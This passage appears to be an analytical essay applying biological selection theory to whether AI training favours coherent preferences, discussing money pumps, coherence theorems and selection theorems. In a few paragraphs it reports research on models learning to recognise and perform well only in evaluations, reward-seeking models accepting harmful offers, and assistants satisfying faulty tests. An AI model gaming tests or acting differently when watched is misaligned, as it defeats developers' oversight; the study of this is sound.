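If a developer copies a model's weights exactly and changes nothing else, the copy has all of its traits. G then equals P, and the response equals the selection differentials, 0.5 and 0.35. If the developer copies only the recipe, only the part of each trait that the recipe caused carries over. Models trained with the same recipe still differ, for instance because they started from different random weights, and the next model does not inherit those differences. Suppose that the recipe accounts for 0.6 of the variance in competence, 0.5 of the variance in coherence, and 0.3 out of the 0.7 covariance between them. The response is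 then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for competence and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for coherence, which is less than half the 0.35 increase in coherence among the selected models.

Holsinger recounts how Arnold used the equation in reverse to study garter snakes in California. Inland snakes have about 16 more body vertebrae and 10 more tail vertebrae than coastal snakes. From the inheritance of both traits, Arnold calculated the selection gradients that would produce these differences. He attributed 91 percent of the difference in body vertebrae to selection on body vertebrae, but only 51 percent of the difference in tail vertebrae to selection on tail vertebrae. He attributed the rest of the tail difference to selection on body vertebrae. The calculation assumes that G stayed the same and that selection drove the populations apart, but Holsinger cautions that isolated populations also drift apart without selection.

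The response to selection can also be written as the genetic covariance between each trait and fitness. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) compare this form with Gβ. The covariance form needs only one analysis, but it cannot distinguish selection on a trait from selection on traits correlated with it. Gβ can, but it covers only the measured traits.

### A counterpart for gradient descent

The formula for training below is a derivation made here with the chain rule, not a published result, although its form follows Frank's law. Write θ for the list of a model's weights, L for its loss and η for the learning rate. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by

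Δθ = −η∇L

where ∇L lists how much the loss would change for a small increase in each weight. Suppose that the weights affect the loss only through certain traits T₁, T₂ and so on, such as the model's competence and its coherence. The chain rule then gives

∇L = Σ_j (∂L/∂T_j) ∇T_j

where ∂L/∂T_j is the effect of trait j on the loss with the other traits held fixed, and ∇T_j lists how much the trait would change with each weight. When the weights change a little, trait i changes by approximately ∇T_i · Δθ, the sum over all weights of the trait's sensitivity to each weight times the change in that weight. Putting the equations together gives

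ΔT_i ≈ −η Σ_j (∇T_i · ∇T_j) ∂L/∂T_j

This has the same form as Gβ. The term −η ∂L/∂T_j replaces the selection gradient β, and is positive if having more of the trait lowers the loss. The *overlap* ∇T_i · ∇T_j replaces G, and is large when weight changes that would raise one trait would also raise the other. A trait can therefore change in training because it affects the loss or because it depends on the same weights as a trait that does.

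In a toy model with two weights, a and b, competence equals a, coherence equals 0.7a + 0.71b, and the loss depends only on competence. If a training step raises a by 0.5 and leaves b alone, competence rises by 0.5 and coherence by 0.35. These are the same numbers as before, but this model has no population. If coherence had depended on b alone, it would not have changed.

The overlap is a property of one model's weights at one moment, while the correlation in P is a property of a set of models, so either can exist without the other. Larger models may be both more competent and more coherent because size helps with each, even if the changes that improve programming within any one model leave its preferences alone. Coherence and competence could also be uncorrelated among published models and still overlap in every one. So we can't infer from a correlation across models how training on competence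 will affect a particular model's coherence. Finding that out requires training experiments.

The derivation relies on several assumptions:

- The listed traits must account for the whole effect of the weights on the loss. No short list does, so there will be another term for everything left out, and it can raise or lower coherence too.
- The traits must change smoothly with the weights. A count of preference cycles jumps from one whole number to the next, but the probability of a cycle, computed from the model's choice probabilities, changes smoothly.
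- The steps must be small. The formula ignores the curvature of the traits, and the overlaps change as the weights do, so predicting the result of a long training run would mean adding up many steps with different overlaps. Arnold's assumption that G stays constant would be hard to defend here.
- The update must be plain gradient descent on the loss in question. Developers often use Adam, a method that rescales the step for each weight and adds momentum from earlier steps. Rescaling changes the overlaps, and momentum adds a term of its own. Training on random batches of data adds noise.

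The assumption that the loss depends on the traits must also be read causally. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* describes a case where rainfall determines both an organism's weight and its fitness. If weight equals rainfall and fitness equals rainfall squared, then fitness equals weight squared, and the derivative of fitness with respect to weight is positive. But feeding the organism would not raise its fitness, because weight has no effect on fitness. Similarly, we could write a model's loss as a function of its coherence simply because both vary with its knowledge of the world. The formula would still predict the change correctly, but ∂L/∂T would no longer show that training selected for coherence.

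### Four ways that coherence and performance may be connected

If coherence rises when developers select for performance, there are at least four possible explanations. The table gives a numerical example of each, with standardised traits and a correlation of 0.7 between competence and coherence. "Success" stands for whatever the filter selects for. A trait's gradient is its coefficient in a regression of success on competence and coherence. The total effect is how much success would change if someone raised coherence by one standard deviation, including any indirect effects.

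| What causes what | Rise in coherence | Gradient for coherence | Total effect of coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence → competence → success | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Coherence ← common cause → competence → success | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Competence → success ← coherence | 0.41 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Competence → success, while coherence lowers success | 0.29 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

A model that keeps reversing its preference between two designs may never finish a program. If consistent preferences make a model more competent, and the filter rewards competence, then there is selection for coherence. But the selection gradient for coherence is zero in a regression that includes competence, because the regression holds competence fixed and coherence affects selection only through competence. Morrissey describes the general problem using an animal's build, which affects survival only through some performance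 such as speed. The gradient for build is positive if a study measures build alone, but falls to zero if the study also measures performance, even though the animals are the same.

Morrissey therefore proposes an "extended" selection gradient that adds up a trait's effects on success by every route. In the example, one standard deviation of coherence adds 0.7 units of competence, and each unit of competence adds 0.5 to success, so the total effect is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. He applied the method to 1,284 female Soay lambs. Birth weight had very little direct effect on whether a lamb survived its first winter, but heavier newborns became heavier by August, and August weight had a considerable effect on survival. Morrissey argues that the total effect is closer to Sober's idea of selection for a trait. This seems right, since Sober's definition requires only that a trait cause success, by whatever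 route. So a zero direct gradient in a comparison of AI models would not show that coherence was a hitchhiker.

**A common cause improves both.** More computing power and data may give a model a fuller picture of the world, which makes its answers more accurate and its choices more consistent. If the consistency doesn't improve its answers, there is selection of coherence but not for it. The differentials and gradients are the same as when coherence improves performance, so no analysis of these three measurements can tell the two cases apart, however large the sample.

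Biologists have been misled by common causes before. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* (Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque, 2022) discusses the example of laying dates in birds. Birds that lay early in the season usually have more offspring, and laying date is partly inherited, so the breeder's rule predicts that laying dates will become earlier over the generations. Often they don't, because laying early does not itself cause the extra young. Birds in good condition, thanks to a favourable environment, both lay early and raise more young. The prediction improves once the model includes condition.

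But someone has to think of the missing cause and measure it. The biologists Thomas Mitchell-Olds and Ruth Shaw warned in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* (1987) that unmeasured factors affecting fitness can seriously complicate such inferences, and they recommended treating a gradient as a provisional hypothesis until experiments confirm it. A badly measured cause can also mislead. In the example where only competence matters, if a fifth of the variation in benchmark scores is noise, a regression that uses the scores in place of true competence gives coherence a gradient of 0.12. Coherence has no effect, but it carries some information about competence that the scores have lost. Benchmarks are imperfect tests of ability, so we should expect a small positive gradient for coherence even if it is a pure hitchhiker.

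Svensson describes how an experiment can settle such a question. Male long-tailed widowbirds in good condition might both grow longer tails and attract more mates, even if the tails themselves had no effect on mating. In 1982, Malte Andersson cut the tails of some males and glued extra length onto others, and the longer tails increased mating success. The equivalent for AI would be to make a model's preferences more coherent while changing as little else as possible, then look at its scores. In the table's example, raising coherence by one standard deviation would raise success by 0.35 if coherence improves competence, and by nothing if the two only share a cause.

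**Consistency is part of the score.** Suppose a benchmark gives credit for a question only if the model answers correctly under five different wordings. A knowledgeable but erratic model then loses marks. In the table, competence has a gradient of 0.3 and consistency a gradient of 0.2, so the differential for consistency is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.41. Consistency is selected for here even if it is useful only for passing the test. However, anyone who measured competence by the benchmark's total score would find no gradient for consistency, because that score already includes it.

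**Coherence lowers performance but accompanies competence, which raises it.** People may prefer an assistant that takes on each user's priorities, and a model with one firm ranking of its own might do this less well. In the table, the filter rewards competence with a gradient of 0.7 and penalises coherence with a gradient of −0.2. Coherence still rises, by 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.29, which is the reverse of what happened to the bugs' thorax. *An early-life survival and reproductive trade-off shapes selection on body size* explains how a trade-off can stay hidden. When two traits both draw on an animal's overall resources, they can increase together even though devoting more of those resources to one leaves less for the other. A larger model might similarly have more capacity for both firm preferences and flexible service, so comparisons between small and large models would not show the conflict.

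These explanations can all be true, and a different one may hold at each filter. Coherence could make no difference to the loss in pretraining, help a model finish long programming tasks in reinforcement learning, and annoy customers.

### Neither measurement nor intention decides

A filter can select for coherence without anyone measuring it. Suppose a scorer records only whether a program passes its tests within an hour. One model prefers database design A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it keeps rewriting its work and runs out of time. Another model has a stable ranking, so it picks a design and finishes. The scores don't record either model's preferences, but coherence caused the better score, and training on those scores would favour it. Sober's toy likewise sorts balls by size without measuring their width.

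In the derivation for gradient descent, this means that ∂L/∂T can be nonzero for a trait that is not part of the loss's definition, as long as changing the trait would change the behaviour that the loss scores. If the loss depends on performance and performance depends on coherence, the chain rule multiplies the two effects, so the product is zero if either effect is zero on the training tasks. A test made up of unrelated questions with one answer each may never present a situation in which circular preferences lower the score. In that case, that filter does not select for avoiding them, however useful coherence would be elsewhere.

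Training also cannot reward behavior that a model never tries. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying certain ways of cheating on their tasks that would have earned high reward, so they keep behaving much as they did after pretraining. Training would likewise be unable to reward a coherent way of choosing that a model never tried.

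Developers decide what counts as success, much as the player of Sober's toy does. Training then selects for whatever causes success, whether or not the developers intended it. The essay's example is a coding assistant rewarded for passing test cases. If some of those cases are wrong, a model that tries only to write correct code gets less reward than one that also satisfies the faulty cases, so training pushes against the motive the developers wanted. Developers who hoped for coherent models but scored only short, separate answers would be in a similar position. Giving models long projects, on the other hand, might select for transitivity even if the developers had never heard of it.

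Intentions matter when they change what someone does, as when developers reject a candidate model before release. *The behavioral selection model* describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks only reward will accept, and the developers can then retrain it or hold it back. Seeking reward can therefore help a model through training but lead developers to reject it before release. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later essay, redraws the process as a diagram of the possible consequences of a model's actions. One possible consequence is that the pattern behind those actions still has influence once the model is in use.

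A company could therefore decide to select for coherent preferences by testing models for cycles and discarding those that have them. But the filter would select for good test results, and for coherence only so far as it produced them. *The behavioral selection model* warns that developers who repeatedly correct a model based on their own evaluations may teach it to behave well in evaluations, or to recognise when it is in one, and considers that this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A model that had learned to recognise the 500 kayaks, horses and sums of money as a test could rank them consistently and still choose in circles when doing real work.

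## Arguments that selection favours coherence

The main theoretical argument for expecting coherent AI starts from the observation that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it wants. Selecting agents for good results should therefore tend to remove the inconsistent ones, even if nobody tests for coherence or knows why those agents did badly.

### What a money pump costs

AI Impacts gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, a quince to an apple, and any fruit to nothing. Suppose it has an apple and $10, and will pay 10 cents to swap any fruit for one it prefers. A trader offers it a quince for the apple, then a pear for the quince, then an apple for the pear. After three swaps the agent has its apple back and $9.70. After 100 swaps it has a quince and no money. The agent agreed to every swap, but it ends up worse off by its own standards,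 because it could have spent the money on more fruit.

Decision theorists call this a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Here the better strategy is to keep the apple and the $10. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with the example of someone who wastes time on taxi rides between cities. He adds that an agent can avoid the loss without having any particular preference. Three pizza toppings can be ranked in six ways, and someone who sticks to any one ranking will never pay to end up back where they started. The argument therefore constrains only the form of an agent's preferences, and an agent that consistently ranked harm above help would be just as safe from the trader.

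An agent that looks ahead can also escape this trader without changing its preferences. Suppose it knows that there will be exactly three offers. It can see that if it accepts the pear, it will then swap the pear for the apple and end up with the fruit it started with, 30 cents poorer. It would rather keep the quince, so it refuses the second offer, having paid 10 cents for a fruit it prefers to the one it started with. The trader's scheme works only on an agent that judges each offer separately or doesn't know what is coming.

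Similar arguments exist for the other requirements of decision theory, such as *independence*, which forbids an agent from reversing its preference between two prizes when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She might still prefer an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam to an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, because missing out on Cardiff would upset her more than missing out on Bangkok. If she holds the Cardiff-or-Amsterdam ticket, she pays $1 to exchange it for the Bangkok-or-Amsterdam one. If the coin toss then gives her Bangkok, she pays another $1 to go to Cardiff instead. Either way, she reaches the city her original ticket would have taken her to, but is $1 or $2 poorer. She too could avoid the loss by foreseeing the second payment and refusing to make the first.

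### A loss matters only if a filter registers it

Coherence arguments do not by themselves make AI systems coherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes this point about agents in general and describes three ways in which they could still end up more coherent. An agent may notice its incoherence and reform its own preferences. The process that produces the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may make it more coherent. Coherent agents may also outcompete incoherent ones.

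Only the last two involve selection. An agent that reforms itself may become more coherent without being selected, just as a person can break a bad habit without having more children. Whether that coherence spreads depends on whether developers or customers keep the agent because of it.

These losses create selection for coherence only if they lower the score that decides which agents continue. Suppose developers train a shopping agent and reward it with the money it saves its user, about $10 per job. In one job out of a thousand, a seller exploits the agent's circular preferences and it loses $1. Circular preferences then cost a tenth of a cent per job on average, while getting 1 percent better at finding bargains is worth 10 cents. If the results of individual jobs have a standard deviation of $2, developers comparing a checkpoint that has circular preferences with one that doesn't would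 have to test each on about 8 million jobs before the expected difference of a tenth of a cent was as large as its standard error. Reinforcement learning can respond to much rarer events than this comparison can detect, because the $1 loss lowers the reward for the job where it happened, but only if some seller in training makes circular offers.

The loss must also fall on someone who can influence development. Grace imagines an assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. The assistant itself loses nothing, so this behaviour is selected against only if the user complains, switches to another product, or otherwise affects what developers reward.

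In another of Grace's examples, an assistant values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days. This is not incoherent, but a user who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball will be annoyed to find that the assistant has bought one for $15. The user's annoyance would select for agreement with the user rather than for coherence. If users' own valuations are consistent, assistants that match them will tend to be consistent too, but coherence would then be carried along rather than selected for. If a user's valuations are inconsistent, the same pressure may favour an assistant that reproduces the inconsistency.

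Even where a filter penalises circular trading, agents can avoid the penalty without having consistent preferences. A shopping agent might learn never to make more than one swap per job. Its preferences would still be circular, and a test like that of Mazeika and colleagues would show this, but nobody could pump money out of it. The filter would have selected for avoiding the loss, and consistent preferences are only one way to do that.

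### Gaps in preferences need not cost anything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley develops a more rigorous version of this objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He checked the theorems that writers on AI safety had often cited as proof that an agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies, and found that none of them proved this.

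The best-known coherence result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, shows that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when they are complete, transitive, independent and continuous. (Continuity rules out prizes that are infinitely better or worse than others.) The theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments are about guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

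Money-pump arguments are meant to justify the four conditions, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book in 2022 with one for each. But Thornley points out that these arguments are not theorems, because they rest on assumptions about how the agent behaves. Gustafsson's arguments for the three conditions other than completeness also assume that the agent's preferences are already complete.

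The money pump for completeness exploits a gap in an agent's preferences. In Thornley's example, the agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. Suppose it starts with the egg and the dollar. If someone offers the album in exchange, the agent may accept, since it does not prefer what it has. If someone then offers the egg without the dollar in exchange for the album, it may accept again, which leaves it a dollar poorer than when it started.

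Thornley replies that nothing forced the agent to accept both trades. It could follow the rule of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album, which it can do because it does not prefer the egg alone to the album. This rule protects it from every money pump for completeness.

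He also argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do at each later step. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule would conflict with its preferences only if it forbade B for being worse than A while the agent preferred B to C. But then C would be worse than A too, and an agent that looks ahead would not have turned down A to be left with two worse options.

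The rule is less helpful to an agent with circular preferences. In the fruit example, once the agent has swapped its apple for a quince, the rule forbids it to take a pear, because it likes the pear less than the apple it turned down. But it prefers the pear to the quince, so following the rule means acting against that preference. The money-pump argument is therefore stronger against circular preferences than against incomplete ones. A filter that penalises losing trades would select against circular preferences, or at least against acting on them, but it might not select against incomplete preferences.

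How far this helps depends on the agent's memory. To follow Thornley's rule, an agent must know which options it has turned down. A language model can find them earlier in the same conversation, but it needs stored notes to find them in previous ones. If trades stretch across many conversations, a filter might favour models that always choose the same way between egg and album, because they need no record. Their choices would then look complete. Under other conditions, the same filter might favour better note-taking and leave the gaps in the models' preferences in place.

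One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong and thought that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of constructing such arguments. The dispute is partly about words. People who defend the term "coherence theorem" use it loosely, for any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency, and such results exist. But the complete class theorem, for example, delivers expected utility only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't explain why a filter would produce such agents. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales also concluded that the inference from "advanced AI will avoid exploitation" to "advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility" fails.

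### The objection that any behaviour is coherent

Shah's objection, that any behaviour fits some utility function, is more basic than Thornley's. Someone who flies to Paris and back has spent money to end up where they started, but this is not a money pump, because they wanted to visit Paris. Likewise, a creature that twitches on the ground might want that series of twitches. So if we know only that an AI maximises expected utility, we cannot predict what it will do, or conclude that it will pursue goals in the ordinary sense or be dangerous.

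Grace replies that Shah's argument concerns what is possible, while forecasts concern what is likely. An argument can make some behaviour much less probable without ruling it out. She also argues that coherence depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on what it does. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit and talk, while the second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, the twitching creature may have conflicting urges. An observer could invent a utility function that fits its behaviour, but that would not remove the conflict or the creature's reasons to resolve it.

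Grace also argues that resolving such conflicts usually makes an agent more goal-directed. If a creature sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to develop an unrelated goal, such as riding dolphins, or a preference for one particular sequence of red and blue balls. With a settled rate, it wastes less and pursues balls more effectively. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans, each undoing the work of the last.

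This moves from coherence as consistent preferences to coherence as the steady pursuit of goals across situations. Grace presents the step as a guess, and it depends on what the agent wanted at the start. For example, an agent with a firm exchange rate between red and blue balls still has no goals about anything else. She is also cautious about how strong the pressure towards coherence is, noting that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent and that they reliably violate expected utility theory in some well-known choices between gambles.

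According to AI Impacts, an agent can reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, faces a realistic loss large enough to be worth attention, wants to fix the inconsistency, and can change its preferences. It may not want to fix it. The agent with the fruit agreed to every swap, so it could just as well conclude that the money was well spent. A language model in ordinary use can't rewrite its own weights, although it could write itself a rule and follow it. Selection by an outside filter has fewer requirements, because a training process that penalises the loss works even on an agent that never notices the loss and wouldn't care if it did.

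In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah explained that he had been arguing against a different claim, that a superintelligent agent must have goals merely because it is intelligent. He doubted, for example, that GPT-3 (a 2020 language model trained to predict text) could be accurately described as caring about things. He accepted that if an agent already has goals to some degree, there is an argument for expecting it to pursue them more consistently, though he did not know how strong the effect would be. Selection against losses can therefore make an agent better at getting what it already wants, but it doesn't apply to an agent that wants nothing, because no trade can leave that agent worse off by its own preferences.

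Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the same discussion that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected-utility maximiser. He compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. He argued that people need not have health points just because one can prove theorems about them and real people die when they suffer too much damage. A doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that proving that health points help doctors decide whom to treat first would still be a great advance. Ngo agreed that this would be useful but thought the notion would still mislead anyone trying to understand or build a liver.

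Ngo's objection is a serious one for the claim that training selects for being an expected-utility maximiser, because a trait can be selected for only if some variants have it and others lack it. But the objection does not apply to narrower traits, such as whether a model pays to trade in circles, given a fixed list of goods and prices. A tester can observe this behaviour and training can respond to it, so we can ask whether there is selection against it without deciding what, if anything, a utility function corresponds to inside the model.

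### Whether local consistency adds up

Yudkowsky has also argued that training could produce coherence without any part of the system representing a utility function. Suppose an agent trades five apples for a book, the book for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples, losing an apple overall. If training penalises sequences like this one, it adjusts the parts of the agent that were responsible until their valuations agree. Yudkowsky thinks that many such local adjustments add up to an imperfect version of a single utility function. He compares this to arithmetic, where a series of valid steps can establish a statement about all numbers without anyone checking it against each one.

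The mathematics supports part of this. If an agent has a strict preference between every two options, and its preferences contain a cycle of any length, they also contain a cycle of three. For example, suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If it prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers A to C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens longer cycles until only three options remain. Training that removed every circular triple would therefore leave one consistent ranking of all the options, even though it only ever involved three options at a time.

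The result no longer holds when the agent never compares some of the options. If A and C never come up together, and neither do B and D, the cycle of four contains no triples for training to correct. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used have 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million triples, and a model would meet few of those triples in ordinary work. So the argument holds only if a model that has learned to avoid self-defeating trades in some cases also avoids them in cases it has never met. Defenders of the argument think this is likely, because avoiding self-defeat helps in almost any task, so training should find and reinforce that skill.

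Selection may favour overall coherence, but a model that is consistent only within each kind of job can earn the same reward. Suppose a model spends up to $20 to save the user an hour when booking travel, and up to $50 to save an hour when buying computing time for programming. Someone could exploit the difference only by arranging trades between the two kinds of job, so if the jobs never overlap, selection won't penalise it. The model would then have a separate ranking of preferences for each kind of job.

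Some critics think selection normally produces many drives, each of which affects behaviour only in some situations. Evolution selected animals for reproductive success, but they ended up with fear, playfulness, friendship and love rather than a single fixed goal of reproducing. These drives presumably spread because they helped animals survive and reproduce, yet animals act on them even when they bring no such benefit. The critics think training, too, is more likely to leave a model with many context-dependent influences on its choices than with one utility function that governs them all.

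The comparison is good evidence that a powerful selection process can produce capable agents without a unified utility function, but it is weaker evidence about future AI. Evolution worked with small brains, slow neurons and environments where an animal seldom lost anything by being inconsistent between contexts. Developers can change training tasks much more quickly, and might combine travel, programming and purchasing in one job with one budget. The $20 and $50 valuations would then waste money, because the model could have saved as much time for less by spending more on travel and less on computing.

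A different worry is that becoming capable and becoming coherent may take different kinds of work. People who want to get more done in the world earn money, study and make powerful friends, while those who want to sort out conflicting desires go on long walks or try living differently for a while. Some spend years on this and accomplish little else. An agent with limited computing power may face the same trade-off, since it would need that power both to learn about the world and to reorganise its own motives. Models also acquire most of their abilities by imitating text that many people wrote for many purposes, and the habits they pick up this way might be very useful without ever becoming coherent.

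The analogy with people depends on human limitations that may not apply to models. A person has to notice a conflict to resolve it by reflection, but gradient descent can adjust a model's habits without the model reflecting on anything. A more persuasive argument is that the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than minds. A job that takes thousands of steps succeeds only if the steps serve the same end. Selecting models that finish long jobs would therefore select directly for this kind of coherence, because it is a cause of their success.

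This reply supports selection for steadiness within a task, but not for consistent preferences about anything outside the task, or for the same goals from one task to the next. A model could learn to adopt whatever goal its instructions contain and pursue it to the end. Each run would then be highly coherent, but the model's weights would not favour any particular goal. Customers would find such a model more useful than one with goals of its own, so the filters that reward steadiness within a task may work against stable goals across tasks.

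### What a selection theorem would have to prove

The AI researcher John Wentworth proposed a way to make such arguments precise in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem shows what kinds of agent a selection process, such as natural selection, model training or competition for profit, will favour in a broad class of environments. It might concern an agent's goals, its picture of the world, or how the two fit together. Wentworth regards the form of an agent's goals as an open question. Coherence theorems usually assign utilities to the outcomes of bets, while AI researchers often assign them to states of the world or to whole histories of those states. Human goals seem to be about things people infer but never directly observe.

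Wentworth acknowledges that the coherence theorems are not selection theorems as they stand. They show only that some other strategy strictly dominates the incoherent one, and we then expect selection to favour the better strategy "all else equal".

But competing agents rarely differ only in coherence. Suppose one shopping agent saves its user $10 per job but loses 30 cents of that to circular trades, and another never trades in circles but saves only $8. The first agent's strategy is dominated, since an agent with the same skills and consistent preferences would save the full $10, though that agent may not exist. A filter that chooses between the two by savings keeps the incoherent one, which saves a net $9.70. A dominated agent is selected against only if it does worse than its actual rivals. A selection theorem for coherence would therefore have to cover which variants training can reach,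 as well as which would be best.

Selection might also favour something other than a single utility function. Wentworth discusses a result about agents with internal state, which roughly means that their choices can depend on what has happened to them so far. Under conditions like those of the coherence theorems, such an agent need not maximise one utility function. It can behave like a committee whose members have different utility functions and which never accepts an outcome that it could improve for one member without making another worse off. Suppose a delivery service has one member who cares about price and one who cares about speed. If it has arranged delivery in two days for $10, it will reject three days for $9, because the member who cares about speed objects. If it had arranged three days for $9, it would reject two days for $10, because the member who cares about price objects.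 It has no overall preference between the two, but it never pays for a series of changes that returns it to where it started, because it only accepts changes that leave no member worse off. Selection against waste would therefore not favour replacing this committee with a single ranking.

A theorem of roughly the required form exists for another trait. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever works 70 percent of the time and the agent will pull it 100 times. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals: the lever working at most 40 times, or more than 40 times. A competent agent chooses the second. As the observer raises the number,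 the agent switches to the first goal at around 70, which reveals its estimate of how often the lever works. The more competent the agent and the longer the goals it can achieve, the more accurate the recovered model must be. Agents that aim only at immediate results need no such model.

The theorem implies that if a filter keeps only agents with this broad competence, all the survivors will have world models, whether or not anyone tested for them. In Sober's terms, it guarantees selection of world models but does not establish selection for them, because it shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent succeeds by using it. Broad competence and world models always occur together among the agents the theorem covers, as flies and dark specks did in the frog's habitat.

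A counterpart for coherence would show that any agent that does nearly as well as possible on some class of tasks must have nearly consistent preferences. Suppose a seller makes circular offers in a share *q* of jobs, and an agent that accepts a full circle of them loses 30 cents. If the agent's average loss from circular trades is at most *ε* dollars per job, it can accept the full circle in at most *ε*/(0.30*q*) of its encounters with such sellers. With a permitted loss of a tenth of a cent and circular offers in half of all jobs, the limit is about 0.7 percent. If only one job in a hundred contains them, the limit rises to 33 percent. An agent could then score within a tenth of a cent of the best possible and still lose money to a third of these sellers, because it rarely meets them.

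Unlike the world-model theorem, this one identifies a cause, because the agent loses the money by going round the circle. But it limits only what the agent does, so an agent with circular preferences that refuses every offer from a stranger also satisfies it. To rule that agent out, the tasks would have to include enough honest strangers with good bargains that the loss from refusing them all would exceed the permitted loss. Even then, an agent could score well without ever settling on a ranking, by remembering what it had turned down, as Thornley's rule requires. A proof that selection favours consistent preferences would need tasks in which that memory is unavailable or would take too many resources to use.

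## Models in which selection favours inconsistent choices

In some models of selection, the most successful agents act differently in identical circumstances or have circular preferences. By contrast, money-pump arguments suggest that selection will tend to remove inconsistency, because they link it to losses.

### Copies that share a fate

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao build a model of this kind for AI agents. Suppose a user asks an assistant to share a document. The assistant can send it, which completes the task, or withhold it, which respects a rule of conduct. A *lineage* is a population of copies of this assistant that each send the document with probability p. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy, and no copy knows in advance which. Copies that took the rewarded action leave m copies each in the next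 generation, and the others leave none.

Suppose the environment rewards sending in 80 percent of generations and withholding in the rest. A copy that always sends succeeds 80 percent of the time, the best any single copy can do, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards withholding. If 80 percent of the copies send and 20 percent withhold, some survive every generation, although a copy's average chance of success falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent.

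The lineage's size is multiplied by mp when the environment rewards sending and by m(1 − p) when it rewards withholding. Because these factors multiply, the long-run growth rate is the average of their logarithms:

ln m + 0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The table gives the part that depends on p. Its last column is for a lineage with m = 2 over ten generations, eight of which reward sending.

| Share of copies that send (p) | How often a copy succeeds | 0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p) | Final size, starting from 1 |
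|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | −0.693 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 68% | −0.500 | 6.9 |
| 0.95 | 77% | −0.640 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 80% | −∞ | 0 |

The slope of the growth term is 0.8/p − 0.2/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.8. The fastest-growing lineage therefore takes each action as often as the environment rewards it, a pattern known as *probability matching*. Kelly's principle is a similar rule that gamblers use to divide their money among the possible outcomes of a bet.

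Always sending gives the largest lineage on average, about 110 copies per initial copy after ten generations, compared with 22 for the matching lineage. But that average comes from an 11 percent chance of 1,024 copies and an 89 percent chance of none.

Matching copies would look erratic in a test of their preferences. Suppose the environment rewards actions A, B and C in 50, 30 and 20 percent of generations, respectively, and the copies choose between any two of them in the same ratio. They choose A over B five times in eight, B over C three times in five, and A over C five times in seven. If each choice is independent, about 21 percent of sets of three choices are circular, not far below the 25 percent that coin flips would produce.

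### What small neural networks learned

Brennan, Lo and Zhao also trained small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, on 144 situations that differed in how much depended on the task and on the rule. In 60 of them the environment never rewarded the task action, and in the other 84 it sometimes rewarded each action. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others learned by reinforcement to repeat rewarded actions. Within each group, some networks trained only on the latest observation, while others also replayed their whole history.

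The researchers measured *growth regret*, the gap between a lineage's growth rate and the best possible one. In the example above, a lineage that sends 95 percent of the time has a regret of 0.14. After 20,000 rounds, the prediction network that replayed its history had a regret of 0.0011, so it had almost matched the reward frequencies. The prediction network without replay had a regret of 0.13. The reinforcement networks did far worse, with regrets of 1.1 with replay and 1.3 without, because they moved towards always taking the action that the environment rewarded more often.

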